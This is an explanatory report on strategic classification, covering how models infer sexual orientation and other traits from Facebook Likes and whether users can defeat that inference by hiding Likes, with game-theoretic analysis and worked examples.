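# Strategic Classification and Hiding Sensitive Traits from Inference Models

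## What can a model infer from Likes, and what does it mean to hide one?

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their data in response. A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into classes, and a computer now usually learns the rule from past examples. A bank might use one to decide who gets a loan, and a mail provider might use one to detect spam. People who know about the rule and care how it classifies them can change the data it uses. For example, a borrower can pay down a credit card the week before applying. Computer scientists and economists analyse this as a game between whoever sets the rule and the people it classifies.

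When Facebook users press a button on pages for bands, films, shops and causes, the platform records each press as a Like. Given enough of a user's Likes, a trained program called an inference model can estimate a trait, meaning a personal characteristic such as sexual orientation, religion or political leaning, which the user may never have stated. Whoever trains and runs the model, often the platform itself, is the model-builder. A user who wants to keep a trait private can withhold some Likes, which means hiding them from the model without adding false ones.

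Some users have serious reasons to object to inferences from their Likes. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of countries that outlaw homosexuality, where an inference could lead to someone's death, and health insurers, who could look for customers with unhealthy habits and raise their premiums. A wrong inference can cause these kinds of harm just as easily.

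### From a list of Likes to a score

The later studies of hiding Likes reuse the data and method of *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). Its sample was 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used myPersonality, a Facebook application that collected psychological test scores along with profiles and Likes. The median volunteer had 68 Likes, but a minority of heavy users raised the average to 170.

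The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each of the 55,814 things that users in the sample had Liked. A cell holds 1 if that user Liked that thing and 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells, roughly 0.3% of the table, hold a 1, so each user is represented by a long row of mostly 0s.

A linear model turns the row into a score by giving each column a weight and adding up the weights of the Likes the user has:

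$$s_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the 1 or 0 for user $i$ and Like $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that Like. The computer learns the weights from users whose trait the researchers already know. A Like with a positive weight is evidence for the trait, and one with a negative weight is evidence against it. Logistic regression, the linear model Kosinski and colleagues used for yes-or-no traits, then adds a constant $c$ to the total $s_i$ and converts the result into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(c+s_i)})$. Since $p$ rises whenever $s_i$ rises, the conversion does not change how users rank.

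Before fitting any weights, Kosinski and colleagues compressed the 55,814 columns into 100 components using singular-value decomposition, a standard technique that, roughly, finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together. For sexual orientation they kept only 30 components, because fewer users had supplied that information. This step doesn't make the model harder to reason about, because each component is a weighted sum of Likes, so a weighted sum of components is also a weighted sum of Likes. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015) converts the component weights back into one weight per Like.

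### A user with five Likes

Daniel is an invented user, and the model's weights in this example are also made up, but the pages he Likes come from the 2013 study. It found *Wicked* and Mac Cosmetics to be good predictors of male homosexuality, Britney Spears a moderate one, and Shaq (the basketball player) a strong predictor of male heterosexuality.

| Daniel's Like | Weight | His score if he hides only this Like |
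|---|---|---|
| Wicked The Musical | +1.4 | 1.1 |
| Mac Cosmetics | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| Britney Spears | +0.6 | 1.9 |
| Curly Fries | +0.1 | 2.4 |
| Shaq | −0.7 | 3.2 |

With all his Likes visible, Daniel scores 2.5. Suppose the model flags every man who scores above 1.3 as having the trait. Daniel can avoid being flagged by hiding *Wicked* alone, which lowers his score to 1.1. Hiding only Mac Cosmetics leaves him at 1.4, still flagged, and hiding Shaq raises his score, because Shaq is the only Like that lowers it.

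With a constant of −3, Daniel's 2.5 becomes a probability of about 38%, and the model flags him even though it rates him more likely straight than gay. Hiding *Wicked* cuts the probability to 13%. Flagging people below 50% is common because model-builders often set the threshold by rank. For example, an advertiser with a budget for a certain number of people targets those with the highest scores. Chen and colleagues flag the top 10% in their experiments, setting the cutoff at the score of the highest-ranked user just outside that group. They note that if Daniel drops out of the top 10%, someone else takes his place, which wouldn't happen with a fixed threshold, but they ignore this effect and consider one user at a time.

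### What 0.88 means

Kosinski and colleagues trained their models on nine tenths of the users and tested them on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out, so each result below is for people the model had not been trained on.

| Contrast | AUC | Where the true answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| African American / Caucasian American | 0.95 | Researchers' inspection of profile pictures |
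| Men / women | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
| Gay / straight men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Democrat / Republican | 0.85 | Facebook profile |
| Christian / Muslim | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Lesbian / straight women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Parents together / separated before user was 21 | 0.60 | Survey |

The AUC, or area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen gay man from the sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

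This differs from the share of men the model classifies correctly, though the two are easy to confuse. The abstract of the 2013 paper describes the model as discriminating correctly "in 88% of cases", and *Toward Psychoinformatics*, an article on computing methods in psychology, reports the results as successful prediction "in more than 80% of the cases". But only 4.3% of the men in the 2013 sample counted as gay, so a useless model that classified every man as straight would be correct for about 96% of them and have an AUC of 0.5.

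A flagged man would want a different figure, the share of flagged men who have the trait. That depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population with the trait. A later, shorter paper by Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), with the same title as the 2015 one, has figures that allow an estimate. In its larger sample from the same application, the base rate for gay men was 4.6%. The paper reports the average number of Likes a flagged man would have to hide, both overall and separately for true positives (flagged men who are gay) and false positives (flagged men who are not). The overall average is the average of the other two weighted by group size, which implies that about 32% of the flagged men were gay.

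Out of 1,000 men, about 46 are gay. The model flags 100 men, of whom roughly 32 are gay and 68 are straight, and it misses the other 14 gay men. That is much better than chance, since flagging 100 men at random would catch only four or five gay men. But the 68 straight men it flags by mistake might also want to hide information from it, even though they don't have the trait.

With 220,489 users, Goethals and colleagues got 0.894 for gay men, 0.778 for lesbian women and 0.821 for Republicans, close to the 2013 numbers. But their data come from the same myPersonality project, so this replicates the modelling more than the sample. The labels are probably a bigger problem. These studies counted a man as gay if his Facebook profile listed him as interested only in men. Men who left that field blank are missing, and they presumably include many of those with the most to hide. They may also Like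 different things from men who are open about being gay, and these datasets can't show how different.

### Why the obvious pages are not the problem

Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay were connected with explicitly gay groups such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign. Goethals and colleagues restate this as a share of the users *predicted* to be gay, but the 2013 figure concerns users whose own profiles gave their orientation. The other 95% or so have no obvious page to remove if they want to keep their orientation private. The model gets its accuracy by adding together many popular, weakly informative Likes, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*.

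Kosinski and colleagues ran their models on random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes from 500 users who each had at least 300. Even one random Like gave better-than-chance predictions, and each further Like helped less than the one before. This suggests that a heavy user who hides Likes at random will barely change the predictions. Daniel did much better because he knew the weights and hid the Likes with the largest ones. Real flagged users who choose this way need to hide fewer than ten Likes on average to no longer be flagged.

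### Four acts that look like hiding

If a user never Likes a page, its entry in the table stays 0 and there is no record of a Like. But the user also gives up whatever the Like was for, such as supporting a cause, following a band, or telling friends.

Goethals and colleagues treat un-Liking something as interchangeable with hiding the Like from the model. This holds provided that the platform deletes its record of the Like, which it may not do. Around the time of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress in 2018, a New York Times reporter found that Facebook kept a record of people the reporter had unfriended and offered no way to remove it. This evidence is old and concerns unfriending, so it shows only that undoing an action on a platform does not necessarily erase the platform's record of it.

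Hiding a Like from other users is a different matter. X, formerly Twitter, made everyone's Likes private in June 2024. Lee (2024), in *You Can No Longer See Users’ ‘Likes’ on X*, quotes the banner: "Your likes are private. Only you can see them." That was slightly overstated, since whoever wrote a post can still see who Liked it, according to Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024). Users can still find their own Likes in a tab on their profile, according to X's help page *How to like a post*.

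The feed-ranking model still receives hidden Likes, so they remain 1s in the table. When X's engineers announced the change, they advised users that "Liking more posts will make your For you timeline better", which would make no sense if the model didn't use Likes. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade outlet, X released its ranking code on January 20, 2026, and the model in that code uses each user's engagement history, including Likes.

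Facebook has a similar setting. Android Authority, a phone news site, explains how to switch categories of Page Likes to "Only me", which changes who can see that section of the profile. Meta (2025), Facebook's owner, gives the example of learning that someone is interested in hiking because they Liked a hiking-related Page, after which they might see hiking groups and ads for boots. The same announcement promises not to show people ads based on their conversations with Meta's AI about religion, sexual orientation or politics. That promise covers only conversations, so it doesn't apply to Daniel's Like for a musical.

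In the example, Daniel hid a Like from the model. Chen and colleagues call this cloaking and proposed it as a tool that platforms could build. The user marks a Like, and the inference procedure drops it from its input and treats the user as if the Like had never happened. Friends can still see the Like, so the user gives up much less by cloaking it than by not Liking at all. But cloaking requires the cooperation of the model-builder, who may be the party the user wants to hide from.

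A cloaked Like becomes a 0 in a row that is already nearly all 0s, so it looks the same in the data as a page the user never came across. This helps the user, because a missing Like doesn't suggest that they have something to hide. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a model-builder could count the absence of a very popular Like as evidence, although their own models use only the Likes that are present.

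Daniel's escape also depended on the model's weights staying the same when he hid *Wicked*. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption because the model-builder either rarely deploys a new model or still trains on the cloaked Likes. But a model-builder who notices people hiding Likes could choose a different model. Two questions for the evidence are therefore whether the user or the model-builder has the advantage when both can adapt, and what changes when users can hide only some of the data that reveals a trait. Daniel can cloak a Like, but his friendships may also reveal the trait. Kosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted sexual orientation from a person's place in the Facebook friendship network.

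## How does strategic classification describe the contest?

Most later research on strategic classification builds on a game that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2015). The paper opens with an example from school admissions. Studies have found that students do better at school when their parents own more books, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learned about the rule could buy books that nobody reads. The number of books would then predict little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to push it up.

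### The Jury and the Contestant

The game has two players. The Jury chooses the classifier, and the Contestant represents everyone the classifier judges. Both know which records people can have (the set $X$), how common each record is (the distribution $\mathcal{D}$), and the cost $c(x,y)$ of changing record $x$ into record $y$. They also know the correct class $h(x)$ of each record, which is +1 if the Jury should accept the person and −1 otherwise.

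The Jury moves first, by publishing a classifier $f$. The Contestant sees $f$ and picks a new record $\Delta(x)$ for each original record $x$, which may be the same as the old one. The payoffs are:

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\,] \qquad\quad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(\Delta(x))-c(x,\Delta(x))\,]$$

The Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly. It sees only the altered record, but the correct answer depends on the original record, because buying books doesn't turn a weak applicant into a strong one. The Contestant gets +1 for each acceptance and −1 for each rejection, minus the cost of any changes.

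Going from rejection to acceptance is therefore worth 1 − (−1) = 2. A rejected person's best response is to change their record only if they can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2, and then to choose the accepted record with the lowest cost. At a cost of exactly 2 they would gain nothing, and the paper assumes they keep their original record. The number 2 comes only from coding the two classes as +1 and −1. The paper's experiments rescale the costs to make people willing to accept higher or lower ones.

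Suppose students do well exactly when their home has at least 100 books, and that buying 50 books costs a family 1.98 in the game's units, so a 51st would exceed the limit of 2. If the school admits everyone with 100 books or more, families with 50 to 99 books buy enough to reach 100, and the school admits their children by mistake. If the school asks for 150 books instead, only families who already had 100 will pay to reach it, and the school is right about everyone again. But families with 100 to 149 books have to buy more to get the result they deserved. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) train classifiers to limit this kind of expense, known as social burden. In their test on credit-card data, they reduced it a good deal with little or no loss of accuracy.

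### Costs that make the Jury's problem easy

The trick of raising the bar works whenever the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

Here $c_2(y)$ is the cost of having record $y$, and $c_1(x)$ is the credit a person gets for already having record $x$. The definition requires every value of $c_1$ to be a value of $c_2$, so that keeping the same record always has zero cost. For books, both functions give the price of the books, so the cost of going from 50 to 100 is the price of the extra 50.

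With a separable cost, a person can profitably get accepted exactly when $c_1(x)$ is greater than the lowest $c_2$ of any accepted record, minus 2. People who need to change their records will all move to the accepted record with that lowest $c_2$, so the Jury loses nothing by replacing even an elaborate classifier with a cutoff on $c_2$. It can find the best cutoff by trying each candidate on a sample of people whose correct class it knows, accounting for how they would respond.

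Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this algorithm will with high probability get the Jury as close as it likes to its best possible payoff in the game. The algorithm is fast even if the correct classification $h$ is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, since the Jury only needs to learn a single cutoff. But the best possible payoff can itself be low, for example if the features that predict the class well are the ones people can change freely.

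For costs in general there is no such shortcut. The same paper proves that finding the Jury's best payoff is NP-hard if the cost is a metric, which means, among other things, that changing $x$ into $y$ costs the same as changing $y$ into $x$. No algorithm can then find the best payoff quickly in every case unless P = NP, even if the Jury knows the correct class of every person. The proof needs only two costs, 1.5 and 2.5, so that moving to some records is worth the cost for a person and moving to others is not. Accepting a record also lets in everyone for whom moving to it is worth the cost, and choosing which records to accept can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle.

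The theorem concerns getting very close to the best payoff, within a gap that shrinks as the population grows. It doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within, say, 5 percentage points. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no single change would improve is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of search problems that researchers believe have no fast general solution.

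### Simulated spammers

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used 15 features, such as the numbers of URLs, words and followers, and based the cost of changing each one on how much business the spammer would lose. Removing URLs has a high cost because a spam message loses much of its point without its link. Adding words loses the spammer little business, so they gave it a tenth of that cost.

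The experiment calculated each spammer's best response instead of observing real ones. It used true costs that differed from the ones the algorithm assumed, since a real Jury would have to guess them. The paper reports that its algorithm beat a standard classifier, a support vector machine, even with a small amount of gaming and sizeable errors in the assumed costs.

In 2021, Levanon and Rosenfeld reran the experiment and gave accuracy figures. Guessing would get 50%.

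| Classifier | Do spammers respond? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 81% |
| Standard | Yes | about 54% |
| The 2015 algorithm, when its assumed cost is nearly right | Yes | about 69% |
| The 2015 algorithm, when its assumed cost is further off | Yes | falls to 50% |
| Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, given the right cost | Yes | about 80% |

So a classifier that ignores gaming loses nearly all its value, and one that anticipates gaming can recover nearly all of it. The 2015 algorithm looks much more fragile in the rerun than in the original paper, but the rerun came from researchers with a competing method. Their 80% result also depends on knowing exactly what each change costs the spammer, and someone trying to predict how people will hide their Likes would know much less.

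### The same game with Likes

To turn this into a game about privacy, let $f(x)=+1$ mean that the inference model flags the user. The user now wants −1, so their payoff is $-f(x')-c(x,x')$, where $x'$ is the row of Likes they leave visible. Escaping a flag is again worth 2. The user can remove Likes but can't invent them, so the cost is

$$c(x,x')=\begin{cases}\sum_j p_j\,(x_j-x'_j) & \text{if } x' \text{ only removes Likes from } x\\ \infty & \text{if } x' \text{ adds any}\end{cases}$$

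The price $p_j$ is what the user gives up by hiding Like $j$. Cloaking reduces personalisation somewhat, because the platform has less information for choosing what to show, and un-Liking also takes away some of the user's self-expression. The infinite price for adding Likes is a simplification, since anyone can Like a page they don't care about.

Daniel, the invented user whose score of 2.5 puts him over the threshold of 1.3, could get below it by hiding *Wicked*. But suppose he relies on that Like for news of tour dates, so hiding it would lose him 2.5 in value. Hiding Mac Cosmetics would lose him 0.7, Curly Fries 0.6 and Britney Spears 0.4. Hiding *Wicked* is now too great a loss, so his best response is to hide Mac Cosmetics and Britney Spears, which lowers his score to 0.8 for a total loss of 1.1.

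Using a value of 2 for everyone also ignores a lot of variation between people. A man who risks prison if the model flags him would give up every Like he has, while someone who is mildly annoyed by an advert might not give up any. The original game can't represent this difference because two people with the same record always respond in the same way.

### Why the easy case doesn't cover hiding

The hide-only cost is not separable. To see this, take one user, A, whose only Like is *Wicked*, and another, B, whose only Like is Mac Cosmetics. If the cost were separable, then because staying put is free, $c_2(A)\le c_1(A)$ and $c_2(B)\le c_1(B)$. Neither user can take on the other's record by hiding Likes, so both of those moves have a positive cost, which means $c_2(B)>c_1(A)$ and $c_2(A)>c_1(B)$. Putting these together:

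$$c_2(B)>c_1(A)\ge c_2(A)>c_1(B)\ge c_2(B)$$

This would make $c_2(B)$ greater than itself, which is impossible.

The argument also holds when the cost is finite. With a separable cost, at least one of any two records can be changed into the other at no cost. That makes sense for books, since a family can throw books away. It makes less sense for spam, where the formula lets a spammer remove a URL at no cost by also losing some followers, and it fails completely for Likes.

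The positive result therefore doesn't carry over directly. Strictly speaking, neither does the hardness result, because it applies to metric costs, which are the same in both directions, and the cost of hiding isn't. Hardt and colleagues extend the positive result to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs. Any cost on a finite population can be written that way, but their general method uses as many separable costs as the square of the number of records. For the 58,466 users in the 2013 Facebook study, that is about 3.4 billion, and the running time grows exponentially with that number.

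*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) is a closer match. It starts from a list of who can pass as whom, and the important question is whether that list is transitive, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. When hiding has no cost, the list is transitive, and the paper gives an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of possible records. When hiding has a cost, the list may not be transitive. If each Like costs 0.6 to hide, a user will hide three but not four, so someone with six telling Likes can pass as someone with three, and someone with three can pass as someone with none, but someone with six can't pass as someone with none.

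Suppose the model-builder wants to flag users with six telling Likes but not those with three. If the model flags people who show more than three, the users with six hide three and escape. It does better to flag everyone who shows any telling Likes. The users with three then hide all of theirs, while those with six can hide only three, so the model flags exactly the users with six. This works only because the users with three hide their Likes. A truthful classifier, under which no one gains by withholding a feature, could not achieve the same result.

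That example is easy to solve, but Zhang and colleagues prove that without transitivity, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, even with only two outcomes such as flagged and not flagged. Their theorem is about non-transitive lists as a whole, so it does not establish whether the list that comes from hiding a few Likes is a hard case. A model-builder can still use methods without guarantees. Levanon and Rosenfeld's 2021 method works with any convex cost, and the hide-only cost is convex if the calculation treats Likes as partly hideable, so their method might extend to this case.

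### Whose hiding hurts the model

In the school example, gaming by weak applicants always lowers the school's accuracy. In the privacy game, the effect depends on who hides. Hiding enough to escape the flag removes an error if the man was a false positive and adds one if he was a true positive. The earlier estimate for 1,000 men, in which the model flags 32 gay and 68 straight men and misses 14 gay men, lets us calculate this effect, assuming the model and its threshold stay fixed.

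| Who hides successfully | Men classified correctly | Men still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 91.8% | 32 gay, 68 straight |
| Only the straight men | 98.6% | 32 gay |
| Only the gay men | 88.6% | 68 straight |
| Everyone flagged | 95.4% | none |

When the trait is rare, the model becomes more accurate if everyone hides, even though it no longer finds anyone. The Jury's payoff is therefore a poor description of what a model-builder wants in such cases. An advertiser would care about how many of the flagged men have the trait, and how many men with the trait the model finds. By those standards too, hiding by false positives helps the model-builder and hiding by true positives hurts it, but hiding by everyone makes the model useless.

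*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends the original game to users who want different things. Some users want a particular label whether or not it is true. Adversarial users want the classifier to be wrong about them. Others want it to be right, and their changes can make it more accurate than if nobody had changed anything. A straight man and a gay man might both hide Likes only to avoid being flagged as gay, but the straight man has the same effect as a user who wants the classifier to be right, and the gay man has the same effect as an adversarial user. An openly gay man who likes the adverts he gets might not want to hide anything.

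The model-builder would even benefit from telling false positives which Likes to hide, if it could do so without also telling true positives. It can't, because it doesn't know who actually has the trait, which is why it needs the model.

### Who moves first, and who can stick to a rule

Hardt's Jury publishes a rule and keeps to it. This makes the contest what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Keeping to the rule matters because the responses change the data. After the school asks for 150 books, it sees only homes with fewer than 100 books and homes with at least 150, so it can't tell from the data where in that gap the cutoff should be. If someone refits the rule on this data and puts the cutoff in the middle, at 125, families with 75 to 99 books will buy enough to qualify the following year.

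Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem for a decision-maker who chooses how much weight to put on data that people can manipulate with some effort. People differ in how well they can manipulate the data, so the decision-maker can't simply subtract the effect. In their illustration, the right weight would be 1 if no one manipulated anything. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond, it might settle at 0.7. The best weight to commit to is lower, perhaps 0.6, because people then manipulate less and the data become more informative. But re-estimating at that point would give a weight of 0.75, so the decision-maker has to resist raising it. A platform that retrains its models automatically, or that competes with others to sell adverts, may find this hard.

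Commitment can matter much less when people can only hide things and hiding is free. Hart, Kremer and Perry's *Evidence Games* (2016) gives the example of a dean setting professors' salaries. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors with bad evidence keep quiet, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing 50, the average of the two silent groups. Promising a salary scale in advance would not help him. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, he would have to pay them at least as much as those with no evidence, who are worth more, and this does no better than paying both groups 50. *Evidence Games* proves that this holds generally under its assumptions, one of which is that people who gain nothing by hiding will tell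 the whole truth.

This result applies only partly to flagging, because the dean can choose any salary, while a model either flags someone or doesn't. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that with a yes-or-no decision, the kind of equilibrium Hart and colleagues rely on may not exist. In his example, a regulator approves an aircraft design only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the design is good. If manufacturers disclosed all their bad test results, the regulator could take silence as a good sign and approve. Manufacturers would then hide bad results, silence would stop being a good sign, and the regulator would reject everything. Hiding would then gain manufacturers nothing, so they would go back to disclosing, and the cycle would repeat. For yes-or-no decisions, Hart and colleagues cite earlier work by Glazer and Rubinstein showing that some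 equilibrium does match the best committed policy, though the players might end up in a different one.

The other limit comes from an experiment. When Osun and Ozbay (2021) had people play a simple evidence game, in a paper also titled *Evidence Games*, the results with and without commitment differed, and commitment was valuable. Hiding a Like also usually has some downside for the user, so the result for hiding with no downside may not apply. When hiding has a downside, a model-builder has some reason to want commitment, but neither theorem quantifies the gain.

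The order of moves can also reverse. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on which side updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers respond to the filter. But if it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter responds to the spammers, and a sensible spammer chooses emails with the retrained filter in mind. The paper also mentions ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares.

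Both sides can do better when users lead. One example is Zrnic and colleagues' linear regression model with a single feature that has a true weight of 1 and that users can push up by at most 2. If the model-builder leads, the paper's formulas give a weight of 0.2, and users push by the full 2, which raises their predictions by 0.4. If users lead, they push by only 1, because they know that pushing harder would make the model-builder give the feature less weight. The weight is then 0.5, users gain 0.5, and the model-builder's avoidable error falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that, for logistic regression, neither side ever does worse when users lead.

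The linear example is fragile because everyone pushes by the same amount, which a model with a constant term could subtract. The logistic version avoids this by letting only one class manipulate, which in the privacy game would mean that only true positives hide. Both versions also treat users as a group that chooses its behaviour together. Daniel can't lead alone, since a model trained on hundreds of thousands of people will have almost the same weights whether or not he hides Mac Cosmetics.

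## What does the theory predict when hiding is free?

Suppose a user can hide any number of Likes without giving anything up. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of free hiding among people who want a favourable decision, such as a loan or a college place. A user with a sensitive trait instead wants the model not to pick them out, and this difference changes the theory's prediction a great deal.

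### Applicants who leave out a test score

The paper's main example is a college that bases admission on SAT and ACT scores and requires at least one of them. An applicant who has taken both tests can choose to report only the better score. The college can't tell this applicant from someone who took only one test because their school didn't offer the other.

In the model, a person's record $x$ lists their features, with a star for any feature they lack. People can replace any feature with a star without penalty, but they can't otherwise change its value. The classifier $f$ gives each record a 1 (accept) or a 0 (reject). Everyone knows $f$ and wants a 1, so a person is accepted if $f$ accepts their original record or any version with features withheld.

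Suppose each score is either high or low. The college would like to accept anyone with a high SAT score, and also people who report only a high ACT score. But if it accepts a high ACT score on its own, everyone with a low SAT score and a high ACT score will report only the ACT. In the paper's example, the college does best to reject people who report only a high ACT score, including those who never took the SAT. It can still accept a high SAT score on its own, because it wants to accept people with a high SAT score even if they are hiding a low ACT score.

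A truthful classifier satisfies $f(x)\ge f(x')$ whenever a person with record $x$ can produce $x'$ by withholding, so no one has a reason to hide anything. When hiding is free, the college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. It can take any other classifier, work out who would get in by hiding, and accept those people on their full records.

To find the best truthful classifier, the college has to decide about linked records together. Suppose 100 applicants have only a high ACT score, and 60 of them would do well. Another 150 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 50 of them would do well. If the college were deciding about the first group alone, it should accept them, because that means 40 mistakes instead of 60. But accepting both groups means 140 mistakes and rejecting both means 110, so the college should reject both.

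Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that the general version is a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Here the two points stand for "accept" and "reject". Every record has a link to each, weighted by the mistakes that result from putting the record on the other side. Other links, with infinite weight, prevent any solution that accepts a record while rejecting someone who could produce it. Minimum cuts can be found quickly, so the best classifier is easy to compute from a full list of records and how common they are. When hiding is not free, as in the case discussed above, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general.

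### What withholding does to a credit model

A bank never has the full list, only a sample, and the minimum-cut method does not specify how to handle a record unlike any in the sample. The paper therefore presents two simpler truthful methods.

The first, called hill-climbing, trains several classifiers that each use a fixed set of features and reject anyone missing any of them. An applicant gets in if at least one classifier accepts them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier has this form.

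The second is logistic regression with no negative weights. If every feature value and every weight is zero or more, removing a feature can never raise the applicant's score. Some features, such as existing debt, should count against an applicant, so the method adds an inverted copy of them, which for debt is a large fixed number minus the debt. Reporting a small debt then adds more points than reporting a large one, and reporting any debt scores at least as high as leaving the box blank.

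The researchers tested these methods on loan applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, kept four features, and deleted 20% of the values at random to represent values missing for innocent reasons. They then computed which features each applicant should withhold. No real applicants withheld anything, so the results show the damage if every applicant chose optimally what to withhold.

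| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: a separate model for each set of available features | 80.8% → 54.5% | 63.1% → 50.8% | 67.0% → 51.1% | 66.5% → 59.0% |
| Standard: fill gaps with the average or commonest value | 79.6% → 79.1% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% |
| Truthful: hill-climbing | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| Truthful: minimum cut | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
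| Truthful: non-negative weights | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |

The arrows run from accuracy when applicants show everything to accuracy when they withhold. The truthful methods have only one accuracy number because applicants gain nothing by withholding.

The first standard method does so badly because it uses a separate model for each set of features. Some of these models are too generous, and applicants hide whatever they must to reach one. Filling gaps is safer on these data. It rewards hiding only if the value the bank fills in looks better than the applicant's real one, which was rare in Australia. In Australia and Poland, filling gaps even ties with hill-climbing, so withholding does not always ruin a classifier that ignores it.

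But that protection weakened when the researchers used all the features instead of four. On the Polish data, which have 64 features, the gap-filling method fell from 72.9% to 50.7%. Non-negative logistic regression, with the numbers sorted into bins, still reached 77.3%. More features give people more to hide, and the Facebook data have tens of thousands of features.

### When people want the other answer

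These results look good for whoever builds the classifier, but they depend on applicants having to show some features to be accepted. Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out that if a person could get in without showing any, everyone could get in by hiding them all. The bank can prevent this by refusing blank applications.

A user who wants to keep a trait private starts from the opposite position. Let $L$ be the set of the user's Likes, and let $f(S)$ be 1 if the model flags someone who shows the set $S$ and 0 if it doesn't. The user can show any subset of $L$, including none of it, and wants a 0. After the user has picked the best subset, the result is

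$$F(L)=\min_{S\subseteq L} f(S)$$

The model flags a user only if it would flag them whichever subset of their Likes they showed. Every user can show the empty set, so there are two cases, depending on whether the model flags a user who shows nothing.

If the model does not flag an empty profile, it flags nobody, because anyone can produce an empty profile. This is true however accurate the model is. In Daniel's case an empty profile scores 0, well below the threshold of 1.3, so he and every other user can always avoid being flagged. The same goes for any model that adds up weights and has a threshold above zero.

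If the model flags an empty profile, users must show something to avoid being flagged. A Like, or a combination of Likes, is *clearing* if the model doesn't flag people who show it. The model then flags exactly the users who have no clearing Like or combination to show. Likes that are evidence for the trait don't help the model-builder, because users can hide them.

Logistic regression leads to the same conclusion. A truthful version for flagging can't have any positive weights, because users would hide those Likes. In Daniel's case, the weights on *Wicked*, Mac Cosmetics, Britney Spears and Curly Fries all drop to zero, and only Shaq keeps its weight of −0.7. The inverted copies that solved the bank's problem don't help here. They work for the bank because a blank box on a loan form looks different from a debt of zero, but a hidden Like looks the same as a page the user never Liked. Anyone,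 including Daniel, could therefore have the inverted feature "did not Like *Wicked*".

### Flagging people who show nothing

Flagging silence is therefore the model-builder's only escape, and for a rare trait it is a poor one. Of every 1,000 men in the sample that Chen and colleagues used, about 46 counted as gay, so a model that flags no one makes 46 mistakes. Now suppose the model flags everyone without a clearing Like. Let $q$ be the share of the 954 other men who have one, and $r$ the share of the 46 who do. The mistakes are the straight men it flags plus the gay men it clears, so flagging silence wins only if

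$$954(1-q)+46r<46$$

| Share of the 46 who have a clearing Like | Share of the 954 who must have one |
|---|---|
| None | more than 95.2% |
| 20% | more than 96.1% |
| 50% | more than 97.6% |
| 80% | more than 99.0% |

Flagging the silent men beats flagging no one only if most of them are gay. If just 5% of straight men have no Likes at all, about 48 straight men are silent, and flagging the silent men can't beat flagging no one, no matter who else clears his Likes.

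Whether a model-builder could find such Likes depends on how many pages people Like. In an invented example, 2% of straight men and 1% of gay men Like each of a set of pages, and within each group, Liking one page is independent of Liking another. If the model doesn't flag any man who Likes at least one page on its list, the list that produces the fewest mistakes has about 367 pages. The model then flags fewer than two men in 1,000, and makes about half a mistake fewer per 1,000 men than it would by flagging no one.

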